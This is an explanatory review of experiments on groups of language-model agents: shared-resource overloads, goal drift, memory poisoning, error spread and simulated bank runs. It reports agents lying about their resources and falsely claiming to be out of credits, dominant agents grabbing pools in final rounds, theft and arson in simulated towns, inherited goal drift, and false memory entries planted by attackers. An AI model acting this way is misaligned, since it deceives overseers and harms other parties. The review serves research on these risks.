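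A coin flip is a demanding standard because the prompt told the agents to win as often as possible, not to prevent overloads. Under the game's scoring, four self-interested agents choosing at random would settle on requesting the resource about 65% of the time, overloading it in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models did about as well as these random agents, and only the larger ones did clearly worse. Overloads harm an operator whatever their cause, but the goal given to the agents was partly responsible for them.

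The gap between larger and smaller models is less certain than it looks. Mori and Johnson caution that they didn't fully control the comparison, because group size, capacity, prompts and the method of adding randomness varied along with the model across the 43 runs. They also report no significance tests. Some of the models were already old when the paper appeared in February 2026. The smaller models included GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, and the larger ones included an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo alongside the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

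The 72.5% overload rate and another figure in the paper can't both be right unless they come from different runs. An overload requires at least three of the four agents, so at that rate the average agent must take part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds. But 19 of the 20 agents in the four-agent runs with large models fell into a behavioural cluster of 42 agents that took part in overloads in only 20.6% of rounds on average.

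The wording of the prompt had a larger effect than model size. Mori and Johnson tested groups of three large-model agents sharing a resource with room for one, and gave all three agents in a group the same personality. Cautious agents overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds, contrarians in 70%, trend-followers in 81% and optimists in 89%.

The cautious prompt also had a drawback. More than half of the agents given it fell into a cluster whose members went, on average, up to 73.5 rounds in a row without obtaining a unit. If the unit is electricity for a pump, that is an outage, and an overload alarm won't detect it.

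### Why copies collide

Copies of an agent that share a stock can succeed if they all draw a moderate amount. When four copies compete for two units, however, they have to act differently from one another, and identical agents with identical information have no obvious way to decide which of them should yield.

In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model try to collect eight balls in ten steps, choosing simultaneously and without messages. In one version, an agent collected a ball only if the other chose a different one. With the models' randomness turned off, the pair never finished. Both agents picked the same ball, then responded to the collision by changing their choices in the same way. Calling one "Leader" and the other "Follower" didn't help, because the labels didn't determine which agent should take which ball.

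Randomness helps only up to a point. If N agents choose independently, with the same probabilities, among K targets, the chance that they all choose different ones is at most

(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K).

The limit per step is 87.5% for two agents and eight balls, and 9.4% for four agents and four targets. More randomness also made the pair worse at a second version of the task, in which both had to choose the same ball.

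Asking each agent to predict the other's choice did not solve the problem either. The predictions were right more than 90% of the time when the agents had to choose the same ball, but only about 30% of the time when they had to choose different ones.

The successful prompt told each agent to divide up the whole job using what both agents could see, and then take the part that matched its label. Identical agents tend to arrive at the same division, so their similarity becomes an advantage. Across all of the ball task's scenarios and variants, Yuan and colleagues raised the success rate from 71.1% with prediction to 99.6%. In GovSim, the same change nearly doubled the total gain, from 207 to 400. Yuan and colleagues designed both the method and the ball task, so the GovSim result is the more independent test. The method also requires distinct public labels and a shared view of the situation.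 One company can give these to its own agents, but agents from rival companies may have neither.

### Larger groups

Most of these experiments use two to five agents, partly because querying a model for every decision is expensive. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoided this expense in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* by asking each model to describe a strategy in plain words and then turn it into a program. Some prompts asked for selfish strategies, and others asked for strategies that put the group first. The programs played 20 rounds in groups of 4 to 256.

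In the game with a regrowing stock, each program chose between restrained and intensive harvesting. If every program harvested intensively at full stock, they permanently destroyed the resource in one round. Group-minded strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini did well together at every group size. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did well in groups of four, even when all the strategies were selfish. But in groups of 64, even its group-minded strategies achieved only half of the possible welfare (the total reward, scaled from worst to best), a failure that a developer who tested only four copies would have missed.

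Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude for their agent. Each user compared results with another user picked at random and tended to copy that user if they were doing better. When the agents played in groups of four, 56% of users ended up with group-minded agents and welfare reached 91% of the possible range. In groups of 64, 19% of users did, and welfare reached 15%.

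This is probably because some small groups happen to contain only group-minded agents, which do well enough for other users to copy them. A group of 64 almost never contains only group-minded agents, and in a mixed group the selfish agents earn more than the group-minded ones. The population can become selfish without any user intending harm.

The percentages depend on how strongly users respond to differences in results, but larger groups remained riskier when the researchers varied this. The simulation also ignores brand loyalty and the cost of switching. It is more useful as evidence that group size affects risk than as a forecast of what users will choose.

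### When one agent has more power

Agents in real systems rarely have equal permissions. To test unequal power, Borah gave four agents a pool of $120, from which each could take up to $30 per round for 12 rounds. The money left after each round doubled, up to the original $120, so the group could take $60 per round indefinitely. In one variant, a "boss" chose last, after seeing what the others took. In another, a "king" also chose last but could take any amount left in the pool. In the harshest variant, the king could also lie to the others about the size of the pool.

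The table shows the share of five runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds, for six of the eleven models.

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

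Across all eleven models, the survival rate fell by 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who could lie. Removing the limit thus reduced survival more than permitting lies did. An agent with administrator rights and no limit on its use of computing time is in much the same position as the king.

A group that survived 12 rounds might not have survived a longer experiment. In the surviving runs that Borah examined, the GPT-4o and o3 kings took little until the final round and then took a large share. The prompt included the number of rounds remaining, so they could stop conserving once there were no later rounds to save for.

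The incentives in Borah's game were very different from those in the energy experiment, so the success of its equal agents does not necessarily contradict the energy result. There, each agent earned what it took plus a share of whatever was left in the pool. Taking $3 instead of leaving it gained an agent only a quarter of a point in that round, compared with a full point if the pool had paid nothing. No agent needed a minimum amount to survive. In the energy experiment, the electricity users received no direct reward for a full reserve, and together they needed more than the reserve could regrow.

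### Rules that agents write themselves

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let five agents in a GovSim fishery make rules to protect their shared resource, as human communities often do. Each agent needed seven units of fish per round, and any agent that ran out of both fish and savings left the game permanently. The agents discussed the situation, wrote laws as short computer programs and voted on them. The software tested each law before the vote and enforced those the agents approved. A law could limit catches, move savings or expel a member.

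Rehm ran each of eight models five times per condition. The percentages are the share of groups that reached round 12 without anyone starving. Expelled members don't count as starved, so a group could succeed even if it had expelled members.

| Sustainable catch (35 needed) | Without law-making | With law-making |
|---|---|---|
| 50 throughout | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

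Law-making seems to help when there is enough fish, but the evidence is weak. The improvement from 52.5% to 75.0% would be statistically significant as a single test (p = 0.035), but not after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons (p = 0.21).

Almost half of the groups without laws failed even though the lake could feed everyone. In the energy experiment, by contrast, abundance always protected the reserve. One difference is that the electricity users couldn't draw more than they needed, whereas the fishers could catch extra fish and save them. A supply large enough for everyone may not protect a resource if agents can hoard.

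In the harshest condition, the lake could no longer feed five agents, so a group had to use savings, remove members or let some starve. The agents often proposed laws to expel members but rarely passed them. Across all three conditions, only 1.6% of proposals whose preview named someone for removal won a majority. Starting with a shared treasury of 100 units raised the share of successful groups from 2.5% to 27.5%, and ten of the eleven groups that succeeded with it kept all five members.

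Rehm also tested how the presentation of a law affected the vote. Agents approved an expulsion 8.3% of the time when the preview named the victim, but 54.7% of the time when the law would take effect later and the preview named nobody. Two thirds of the voters who saw the usual summary of the delayed law mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so they hadn't simply overlooked it. An operator who lets agents approve one another's rules therefore can't assume that they will reject a rule that does harm later.

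### Do more capable agents do worse?

Mori and Johnson present their result as evidence that smarter agents can make a group behave less intelligently. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), which Borah summarises, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues similarly found that reasoning models contributed less to a common good and more often refused to pay to punish free-riders. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite work by Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) in which capable models failed to coordinate even when coordinating cost nothing.

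Borah's results don't fit a simple trend. GPT-4o kept the pool going in every run with a boss or an honest king, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini did so in none. But the newer GPT-5 failed in every run with a king. Comparisons between models can't identify the cause, because the models also differ in their training, age and maker.

In a separate test by Borah, GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions, but its groups still collapsed after a single round when the dominant agent, or king, was honest. Across six models, the pool tended to last less time when the king took a larger share (a correlation of −0.93). This is partly because the game ends if the king takes everything, but the result is consistent with a failure of restraint rather than arithmetic.

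A cleaner test keeps the model fixed and lets it reason for longer, as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did at their higher scarcity level. Gemini's shortfall fell from 45.5% to 10.2%. GPT's rose from 39.4% to 46.3% and Grok's barely changed, but both differences could be due to chance. In Rehm's harshest condition, extended reasoning raised the share of successful groups from 2.5% to 27.5%, as much as the treasury did. However, all eleven successful groups had removed members, so the agents did better by deciding who should leave rather than by finding a way to feed everyone.

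These results are enough to reject the general claim that more capable agents do worse. The effect of capability may depend on the resource. Longer reasoning can help agents see that a shared stock will run out, but at a crowded bar it may lead copies of a model with the same information to make the same choice. This is only a hypothesis, because none of these studies compared the same models on both kinds of resource at different levels of reasoning. All of the studies also predate the strongest models of autumn 2026.

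### Limits of the experiments

The most reliable findings come from changing one condition while keeping everything else the same, as in the energy experiment. The failure rates are much less likely to hold in other settings, because small changes in wording can alter them drastically. Besides the range from 25% to 89% in the El Farol game, Rehm found that under severe scarcity agents accepted their own removal 91% of the time after a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time after one about self-interest. Deployed agents have far longer prompts, usually written by people who weren't thinking about shared resources.

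Most groups also consisted of copies of one model. A mixed group might avoid some collisions, but mixing models doesn't guarantee good results. In the study by Willis and colleagues, simulated users could choose among three models, and large groups still did badly. The same study suggests that tests with four or five agents may overestimate how well larger groups would do.

The runs also lasted only 12 or 24 rounds, which left little time for agents to learn from a failure or for slow damage to appear. A trading or network-management agent could make that many decisions in minutes.

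The resources were deliberately simple. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that a study of real energy storage would need to model charging limits, network constraints and the wear of a particular battery type. Real systems also have operators, prices and quotas, which might stop a group before it empties a reserve. But real demand fluctuates and meters fail, while the simulated users always knew exactly how much was left.

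These experiments made little use of memory. The electricity users saw the current state of the reserve but no record of how much each user had drawn, and Borah's agents received brief summaries of earlier rounds. In both experiments, the agents received the principal's instructions unchanged in every round, so the groups that failed did so without any goal drift.

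## Experiments on memory, changing goals and spreading errors

An agent that works for weeks doesn't always have its principal's instructions available. It may have only its notes on them, along with notes from other agents, so an old remark or someone else's mistake can steer its work. There are fewer experiments on this than on shared resources, and most study long conversations rather than lasting memory.

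### How a note becomes an instruction

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, argues that persistence changes what stored information can do, because an old record can authorise a new action. For example, a stored login may keep working after the user meant it to lapse. A months-old summary may override fresh evidence because the memory search ranks it higher.

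This example uses invented numbers to show how this could exhaust a shared resource. Five agents share a computing cluster that can supply 100 units at a time. Each agent needs 18 units, so together they need 90. The cluster's scheduler fills requests in the order they arrive and refuses any that it can't fill completely.

1. An agent writes a note. For one week, a fault cuts its deliveries by a sixth. It works out that a request for 21.6 units will bring the 18 it needs, and writes "ask for 20% more".
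2. The software stores the note in a memory that all five agents can read. It doesn't store the reason for the note.
3. The agents retrieve the note. By then an engineer has repaired the fault, but a search for advice on computing requests still finds the sentence.
4. They read it as an instruction, since nothing marks it as temporary or as one agent's workaround.
5. They act on it. Each requests 21.6 units, or 108 in total. The scheduler fills four requests and refuses the fifth, because only 13.6 units are left.
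6. The fifth agent writes a new note: "Refused, supply is short. Ask for another 20%."

The agents then go through steps 2 to 6 again with the new note.

| Times the agents have raised requests | Request per agent | Total requested | Agents served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.0 | 90.0 | 5 |
| 1 | 21.6 | 108.0 | 4 |
| 2 | 25.9 | 129.6 | 3 |
| 3 | 31.1 | 155.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 37.3 | 186.6 | 2 |

In the end, three of the five agents get nothing from a cluster that could serve them all. Their needs never changed, and the refusals they recorded really happened. But the notes omit that the agents' own requests caused the refusals, so an agent that checked the records would find plenty of evidence that supply was short.

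The allocation rule matters too. If the scheduler had divided the 100 units equally after the first increase, each agent would have received 20 units, and all of them would have had enough. An expiry date on the first note would also have stopped the loop.

### Goal drift over long runs

In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured goal drift in a stock-trading simulation. An agent ran a fund and was told either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions, while messages in the simulation pushed it towards the other goal. Some runs exceeded 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words). All the agents drifted more when they had to adapt over a long period under pressure.

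Arike and colleagues found that the agents became more prone to pattern-matching as the text grew longer, meaning that an agent tends to continue whatever behaviour fills that text, even if it no longer fits the instructions at the top.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*. The agents had to maximise profit for 30 steps while receiving messages such as emails from stakeholders worried about pollution. The drift score runs from 0 to 1 and, once the whole budget is invested, equals the share of the money in stocks that serve the wrong goal. In ten runs per model, GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, drifted, while the newer models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba showed practically no drift.

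Some newer models can still drift when they continue a run that has already gone off course. Menon and colleagues had newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted from its goal. Each model received the original goal and the full record of the first 30 steps, then continued for ten more. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. Models that reason before they answer resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

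In a harder test, the agent was instructed to minimise emissions until it passed a set threshold and then to maximise profit. GPT-4o-mini handled the first phase and ten steps of the second before a newer model took over. When the first phase lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten steps of taking over.

Most of the other models identified the right goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but they didn't sell the environmental stocks the fund already held, even though the instructions explicitly covered existing holdings. An operator who read only the agent's reasoning would see the correct goal and could miss that much of the fund was still invested for the old one.

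An agent's history can also make it ignore a change its principal did authorise. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues had a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its main instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did too. If the treasurer in the earlier example lowers the cash floor from thirty days to twenty, an agent with months of thirty-day decisions in its record may keep applying the old floor.

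A short test of whether models follow their main instructions wouldn't reliably identify the vulnerable ones. Menon and colleagues gave each model a profit goal in its main instructions and a contradictory request in the next message. Both GPT-5 models followed the main instructions in every run. Qwen3-235B did so next most often, even though it was one of the models most likely to inherit drift. The Gemini models usually followed the later message, although they had performed well when the main instructions changed.

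It is hard to say how common inherited drift would be in practice. In the first takeover test, every model took over the same GPT-4o-mini run, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. The effect was also much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. After a takeover under pressure, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift, though each test there used only five runs. Menon and colleagues suspect the effect was weaker because sorting a queue leaves less room for ambiguity than running a fund.

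### Memory or just a long context?

In these trading experiments, the agent reads its predecessor's messages as part of its context, the text that the model processes at once, and doesn't look anything up in a memory store. An operator could prevent problems from those messages by starting a fresh session, but bad notes in a memory store would survive the restart.

Menon and colleagues' results partly separate the effect of a context's content from the effect of its length. The same models faced the same kind of pressure for 30 steps without drifting, so a long record alone wasn't enough to cause drift. They did drift after reading a record of another agent's drift. The comparison between goal switches is less clear. Drift was worse after a 32-step first phase than after a 16-step one, but the longer phase also contained more examples of the old goal and gave the models more time to buy the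 wrong stocks.

To isolate the effect of memory, researchers need to run the same agent with and without it. *Ego2World* (2026), which turns videos of people cooking into simulated kitchens, makes this comparison for an agent completing a series of tasks. The kitchen doesn't reset between tasks, so an early mistake can affect later tasks. The agent carries over either no memory of objects, a limited memory that forgets selectively, or everything it has recorded. With full memory, it consulted its vision model less often in the early tasks and scored higher on accuracy.

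This is good evidence that memory helps an agent keep track of its surroundings, but the experiment didn't test whether memory changes the agent's goal. Looking less often is also likely to cause errors in a shared environment, because the agent relies more on its record, which becomes wrong as soon as another agent moves something.

Other systems store lessons rather than the locations of objects. *Argus* (2026) lists several, including Reflexion, which keeps feedback from earlier attempts, Voyager, which saves skills as runnable programs, and Agent Workflow Memory, which extracts reusable procedures from past runs. Ding and colleagues warn that an agent may replay a skill it learned from one success in a situation where it no longer fits. The "ask for 20% more" note can be hazardous for the same reason.

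*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes an agent that worked for ten days and reproduced a published research result. The agent's early notes changed what it did later, and retraining can't have caused this because nobody retrained the model during the run. But there was only one run and no matching agent without notes to compare it with, so we can't tell how large the effect was or whether the notes helped more than they hurt.

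A direct test of memory's effect on goals would compare agents whose contexts include the stored note with agents whose contexts have neutral text of the same length in its place. Neither the trading experiments nor the kitchen experiment did this, so the claim that persistent memory causes goal drift still rests mainly on the mechanism and on evidence from long contexts.

### Two weeks in a simulated town

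*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a real deployment, in which many agents build up memories side by side. The researchers' company, Emergence AI, ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Four of the towns each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth mixed the four models.

Every agent had three kinds of memory: an automatic log of events, a diary that it wrote and reread, and a record of its relationships with the others. The agents could trade computing credits, propose laws and vote on them. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the software still allowed them. An agent died if it ran out of energy or the others voted to remove it.

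| Model in the town | Alive after 15 days | Thefts, assaults and arson | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 332 votes, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose steadily throughout | Moderate number of votes |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within four days | Rose rapidly until the collapse | Few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Very few | None |
| All four models | 3 | 237, mostly early | Most votes of any town, often split |

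Operators can probably learn the most from the GPT-5-mini town. Its agents broke hardly any rules, but they didn't coordinate or vote on any of the proposals, and all of them died. They would have scored well on a safety test that counted only prohibited actions.

Akkil and colleagues report that agents behaved differently around other models. Grok agents broke rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but in 0.4% in the mixed town, while the rate for Claude agents rose from 0% to 0.04%. Akkil and colleagues interpret this as norms passing between agents in both directions. The drop for Grok is large enough to take seriously, although it comes from only three agents. The rise for Claude could easily be chance, since it consists of three actions out of 8,168, all by one agent.

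An agent's behaviour also did not depend on its model alone. In the mixed town, two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 offences, and the third committed three. The three agents had different roles and accumulated different memories, and either difference could explain the gap.

The study can't show what memory contributed to these results, because every town had the same memory system and only the models differed. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and say the overall pattern was consistent, but the figures come from one representative run per town. They also used cheaper models rather than each company's best.

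One episode shows how a false shared record can direct a group's work. After seven agents in the mixed town had died, the town hall's records listed a proposal to create a new agent called Lux as implemented. Lux never appeared, but the survivors spent several days preparing for its arrival. They adopted a welcome protocol and a law to restore the town's archives, and published a letter to Lux. The proposal's official status was enough to convince them, without anyone deceiving them.

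### Planted memories

An attacker could exploit the same trust in stored records. Ding and colleagues describe how a false entry planted during an ordinary interaction might take effect much later, after the attacker's session has ended. A filter that checks only the current request would miss the harmful text, because it is already in memory.

An honest summary can cause similar trouble if it drops the date or account number that a later action needs. Ding and colleagues point out that such a summary may still score well on a general test of recall. Common memory tests are therefore a poor guide to safety, because an agent can score well by retrieving most of the facts even if it gets the one a payment depends on wrong.

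Ding and colleagues found that research focuses more on storing and retrieving information than on controlling, repairing or removing it. Their collection doesn't cover the whole field, but the imbalance suggests that operators have better tools for giving agents a memory than for correcting or removing what they store.

### What memory makes possible

Removing persistent memory altogether would avoid these problems but create others. In the models of repeated play, agents needed some record of the past to reward restraint or punish agents that took too much. A record also lets people check what agents claim.

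The agents in the Claude town committed no thefts, assaults or arson, and without the ledger they would have looked entirely honest. By checking the agents' statements against the ledger, Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases, the most in any town, in which an agent told others that it had run out of credits and would shut down when it still had some.

The records also showed that some accusations against agents were false. Akkil and colleagues used a language model to search for deception, and it flagged 28 statements in the mixed town. The ledger and logs confirmed that 12 were deceptive, but seven were false alarms and nine could not be checked. Across the towns, the false alarms included truthful reports of theft and arson that the model had classified as inventions. An operator who punished agents based on those flags alone would have penalised some for reporting misconduct.

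Evidence that memory makes agents cooperate is much weaker. The agents could label one another, for example as allies or rivals, and consult those labels later. But the Gemini town recorded the most relationships, 43 of a possible 90, and its offences rose throughout the run. Akkil and colleagues didn't test a town without relationship records, so the records may have helped a little or not at all. A reputation can deter misconduct only if other agents consult it and change how they treat the offender.

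### How one false statement spreads through a team

A false entry in shared memory can reach every agent that reads it, but agents also pass on errors in ordinary messages. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a single false statement in teams of agents and tracked it. They counted an agent as adopting the statement if it repeated or relied on it, but not if it mentioned the statement only to reject it.

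Their model resembles those used for infectious diseases. Let pᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i holds the false belief in round t. Let β be the chance that reading one agent's false output makes the reader adopt the belief, and δ the chance that an agent drops it in a given round. Then

pᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)pᵢ(t) + [1 − pᵢ(t)] × [1 − ∏(1 − βpⱼ(t))],

where the product ∏ covers every agent j whose output agent i reads. The first term is the chance that the agent already held the belief and kept it. The second is the chance that it didn't hold the belief and picked it up from at least one colleague.

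| Team structure | β | δ | Final share of agents with the false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central hub | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Layers | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Layers with sideways links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Decentralised | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

These values come from fitting the equation to the experiments, and the fitted curves closely matched the observed spread. Agents corrected the error slowly. Even in the decentralised team, where δ was highest, an agent dropped the false belief only about once in 40 rounds.

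In the decentralised team, a low chance of adoption per message also offers little protection, because messages are repeated. An agent that hears the statement from one colleague adopts it 37% of the time. If two colleagues repeat it, the chance rises to 1 − 0.63² = 60%, and with four it is 84%. The agent treats each repetition as another reason to believe the statement, even though all four colleagues may have got it from the same source.

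Xie and colleagues also derive a warning sign: a rare error initially grows if βρ is greater than δ, where ρ (the spectral radius) measures how strongly the links feed back into one another. In a team of five agents that all read one another, ρ is 4. At the decentralised team's fitted values, βρ would then be 1.48, about 59 times δ. Making agents more sceptical would stop the initial growth only if it cut β from 0.37 to about 0.006.

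In a strictly one-way chain, no output returns to an earlier agent, so ρ is zero and the formula gives no warning, even though the first agent's error can still reach the last agent.

Xie and colleagues planted the errors themselves, so their results show how far a false statement spreads once it is in the team, but not how often agents would introduce one on their own.

### When teams catch more errors than they add

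In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the team with a central hub ended up entirely wrong. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) seems to show the opposite, that a central coordinator contains errors best. Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and structure, and gave teams and single agents equal computing budgets.

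Kim and colleagues report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in teams whose members worked independently, 7.8 in decentralised teams, 5.1 in teams that combined central coordination with direct messages, and 4.4 in teams with only a central coordinator. These factors estimate how much extra work the agents' coordination failures caused, based on records of each run, not how many more wrong answers the teams gave. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The estimated growth in errors also didn't significantly predict performance after the researchers accounted for other features of the teams (p = 0.658).

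The task made a much bigger difference. The table shows the average completion rate for three of the six task sets.

| Task | Single agent | Central coordinator | Decentralised | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% | about 55% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% | 44.4% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% | 17.0% |

In financial analysis, a central coordinator cut the failure rate from 65% to 37%. One agent could study company filings while another read the news, and the coordinator combined their findings. In Minecraft, each step depended on the one before. A team would assign one agent to look up a recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to make the item, although a single agent could do the whole job in three turns. The computing budget was fixed, so messages between agents also left less computing for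 the task. Splitting up the steps and sending messages therefore contributed to the poor Minecraft results, along with any mistakes the agents copied from one another.

Long chains of dependent steps are difficult even for a single agent. Reid and colleagues point out that early errors in a long plan compound without feedback on whether the plan is good. For example, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes completes a 100-step plan without error only 37% of the time. Having a second agent check the work partway through such a plan may be worthwhile, even if dividing up the steps isn't.

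The seemingly conflicting results on central coordinators can be reconciled. Xie and colleagues followed an error already in the team, whereas Kim and colleagues measured all the work a team did. A coordinator sees every contribution, so it is well placed to catch mistakes, but it can pass any it misses to everybody.

### When different models make the same mistake

A check by a second agent helps less if both agents tend to be wrong about the same things. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish two ways this can happen. In monoculture collapse, agents built on similar models make errors that have a common cause. In conformity bias, agents reinforce one another's errors instead of evaluating them independently. The final answers can look identical in both cases, but an operator can tell the two apart by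 recording each agent's answer before the agents exchange messages. If the agents were already wrong in the same way, giving them more time to think independently won't help, but a different source of information might.

Chance could explain some of the agreement reported earlier, where two models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60% of the time. If each model picked a wrong answer at random, the two would agree a third of the time on questions with four options and a ninth of the time on questions with ten.

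Both the 60% figure and how often the two models are wrong on the same question matter to an operator. Suppose two models each get 10 out of 100 questions wrong, and the operator accepts an answer only when both agree. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on one question on average, and the operator accepts an average of 0.6 wrong answers. If they get the same ten questions wrong, the operator accepts an average of six.

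Comparing answers is better than trusting one model in either case, since a single model would let all ten errors through. But the reduction in errors ranges from 40% to 94%, and the operator can't tell from the 60% figure alone which to expect. As with the earlier common-cause calculation, the operator would have to measure the overlap by testing both models on the same real cases.

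## Simulated financial systems

The bank-run model described earlier can't predict whether depositors will run. Researchers have put AI agents into simulated funds, banks and stock markets to see whether they start runs, and the results seem to conflict. In one study language models don't run on a strong fund, in another they ruin most banks, and in a third, whether investors share a model hardly affects a market-wide sell-off.

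### Investors that learn by trial and error

The European Central Bank research bulletin *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of a mutual fund. Each investor either redeems its shares early or stays until the fund's investment pays off.

The researchers varied the fund's fundamentals, meaning how good its investment is. The fund is insolvent whatever the investors do if fundamentals are weak enough, and survives even if everybody redeems if they are strong enough. In the middle range, each investor does best by doing what the others do, as in the bank-run model.

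Some of the investors were Q-learning programs. Q-learning is a form of trial-and-error learning in which a program estimates what each action earns and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. In its simplest form, it updates the estimate after each try:

new estimate = old estimate + a × (payoff − old estimate),

where a, between 0 and 1, sets how fast it learns. Now and then the program tries an action at random, in case its estimates are wrong.

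When the investment carried some risk of default, all the Q-learning investors redeemed, even when fundamentals were strong. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", in which a learner that has had a bad outcome avoids similar choices, including ones that would turn out well.

Suppose that redeeming always pays 1, while staying pays 1.30 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1.17. A program that has learned this average, with a = 0.3, cuts its estimate to 0.82 after a single default. It then redeems except in rare random trials, so it collects little of the evidence that would correct the estimate. Two successful stays in a row would bring the estimate back above 1, but the trials may go badly if the other investors have also learned to redeem.

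Overestimates of the return from staying invested don't last as long as underestimates, because a program that overestimates the return stays and learns what it actually is. The remaining errors therefore push every program towards leaving. Unlike pricing programs that learn to collude, these investors coordinate on an outcome that hurts them all.

The result depends on the default risk. In *Ex Machina*, the underlying working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, Q-learning investors who did not face that risk all stayed when fundamentals were strong and settled on a sharp cut-off in the middle range. The result also depends on how little the programs explored, so it may not apply to a trading firm that trains its system on a large set of simulated defaults. The ECB bulletin cites an estimate that algorithmic trading based on machine learning makes up 60–70% of stock trading in the United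 States and other major markets, but the estimate doesn't measure how many of those systems learn this way.

### Language models in the middle range

Anand and colleagues ran the same game with language models, which reason from the prompt instead of learning from past payoffs. Default risk barely affected the models. They all redeemed when fundamentals were weak, and none did when fundamentals were strong.

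In the middle range, some investors redeemed and others stayed, although they were identical and had the same instructions. Anand and colleagues used a language model to classify the investors' written reasoning, and found that the investors disagreed about what the others would do. Economic theory allows either outcome, and the prompt favoured neither.

Written reasoning doesn't always reveal what drove a decision, but a second experiment supports this reading. Each investor received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fundamentals instead of the true value. These differing estimates made the investors behave more alike. An investor with a low estimate can infer that the others probably have low estimates too and will redeem, while one with a high estimate can infer the opposite. The language models converged on a cut-off for redeeming close to the one that theory predicts.

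This made them more predictable but not necessarily safer, because they all redeem when the estimates fall below the cut-off. The Q-learning investors still redeemed too often even with private estimates.

### Fifteen depositors and one bank

Fu and colleagues found much more fragility among language models. In their framework, FRAIL, fifteen depositors hold a total of 15 units in a bank and can stay or withdraw in each of twelve rounds. The bank has 1.125 units of cash and 15.075 units of long-term assets. Each unit of those assets pays 1.131 at maturity but only 0.85 if sold early. Depositors who stay to the end receive 1.114 per unit, and those who withdraw receive 1.

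The bank becomes insolvent once withdrawals exceed 8.48 units, or 57% of deposits. If it fails at that point, a fire sale leaves the remaining depositors with about 0.84 per unit. Staying therefore gains 0.11 if the bank survives and loses about 0.16 if it fails. A depositor that could decide only once should withdraw unless it put the bank's chance of survival at roughly 59% or more, so withdrawing can be the right choice even for an agent that thinks the bank will probably survive.

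Fu and colleagues tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, with five episodes per model in each setting. All the agents in an episode ran on the same model. Of the 35 banks, 27 (77%) failed. Every bank failed with four of the models, while all five survived with DeepSeek's model. That model ran at a lower reasoning setting than the provider's default, so its good result may not be due to the model alone.

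The second setting was debt rollover, in which a borrower has to keep renewing short-term loans until its own assets mature. The borrower owes eight creditors one unit each, plus interest. Two loans fall due in each of rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7, and a creditor whose loan is due can demand repayment or extend the loan by one round. Of the 35 borrowers, 29 defaulted (83%), 26 of them before their first assets matured in round 4. Every borrower defaulted in the runs with DeepSeek's agents, although its agents had earlier saved every bank.

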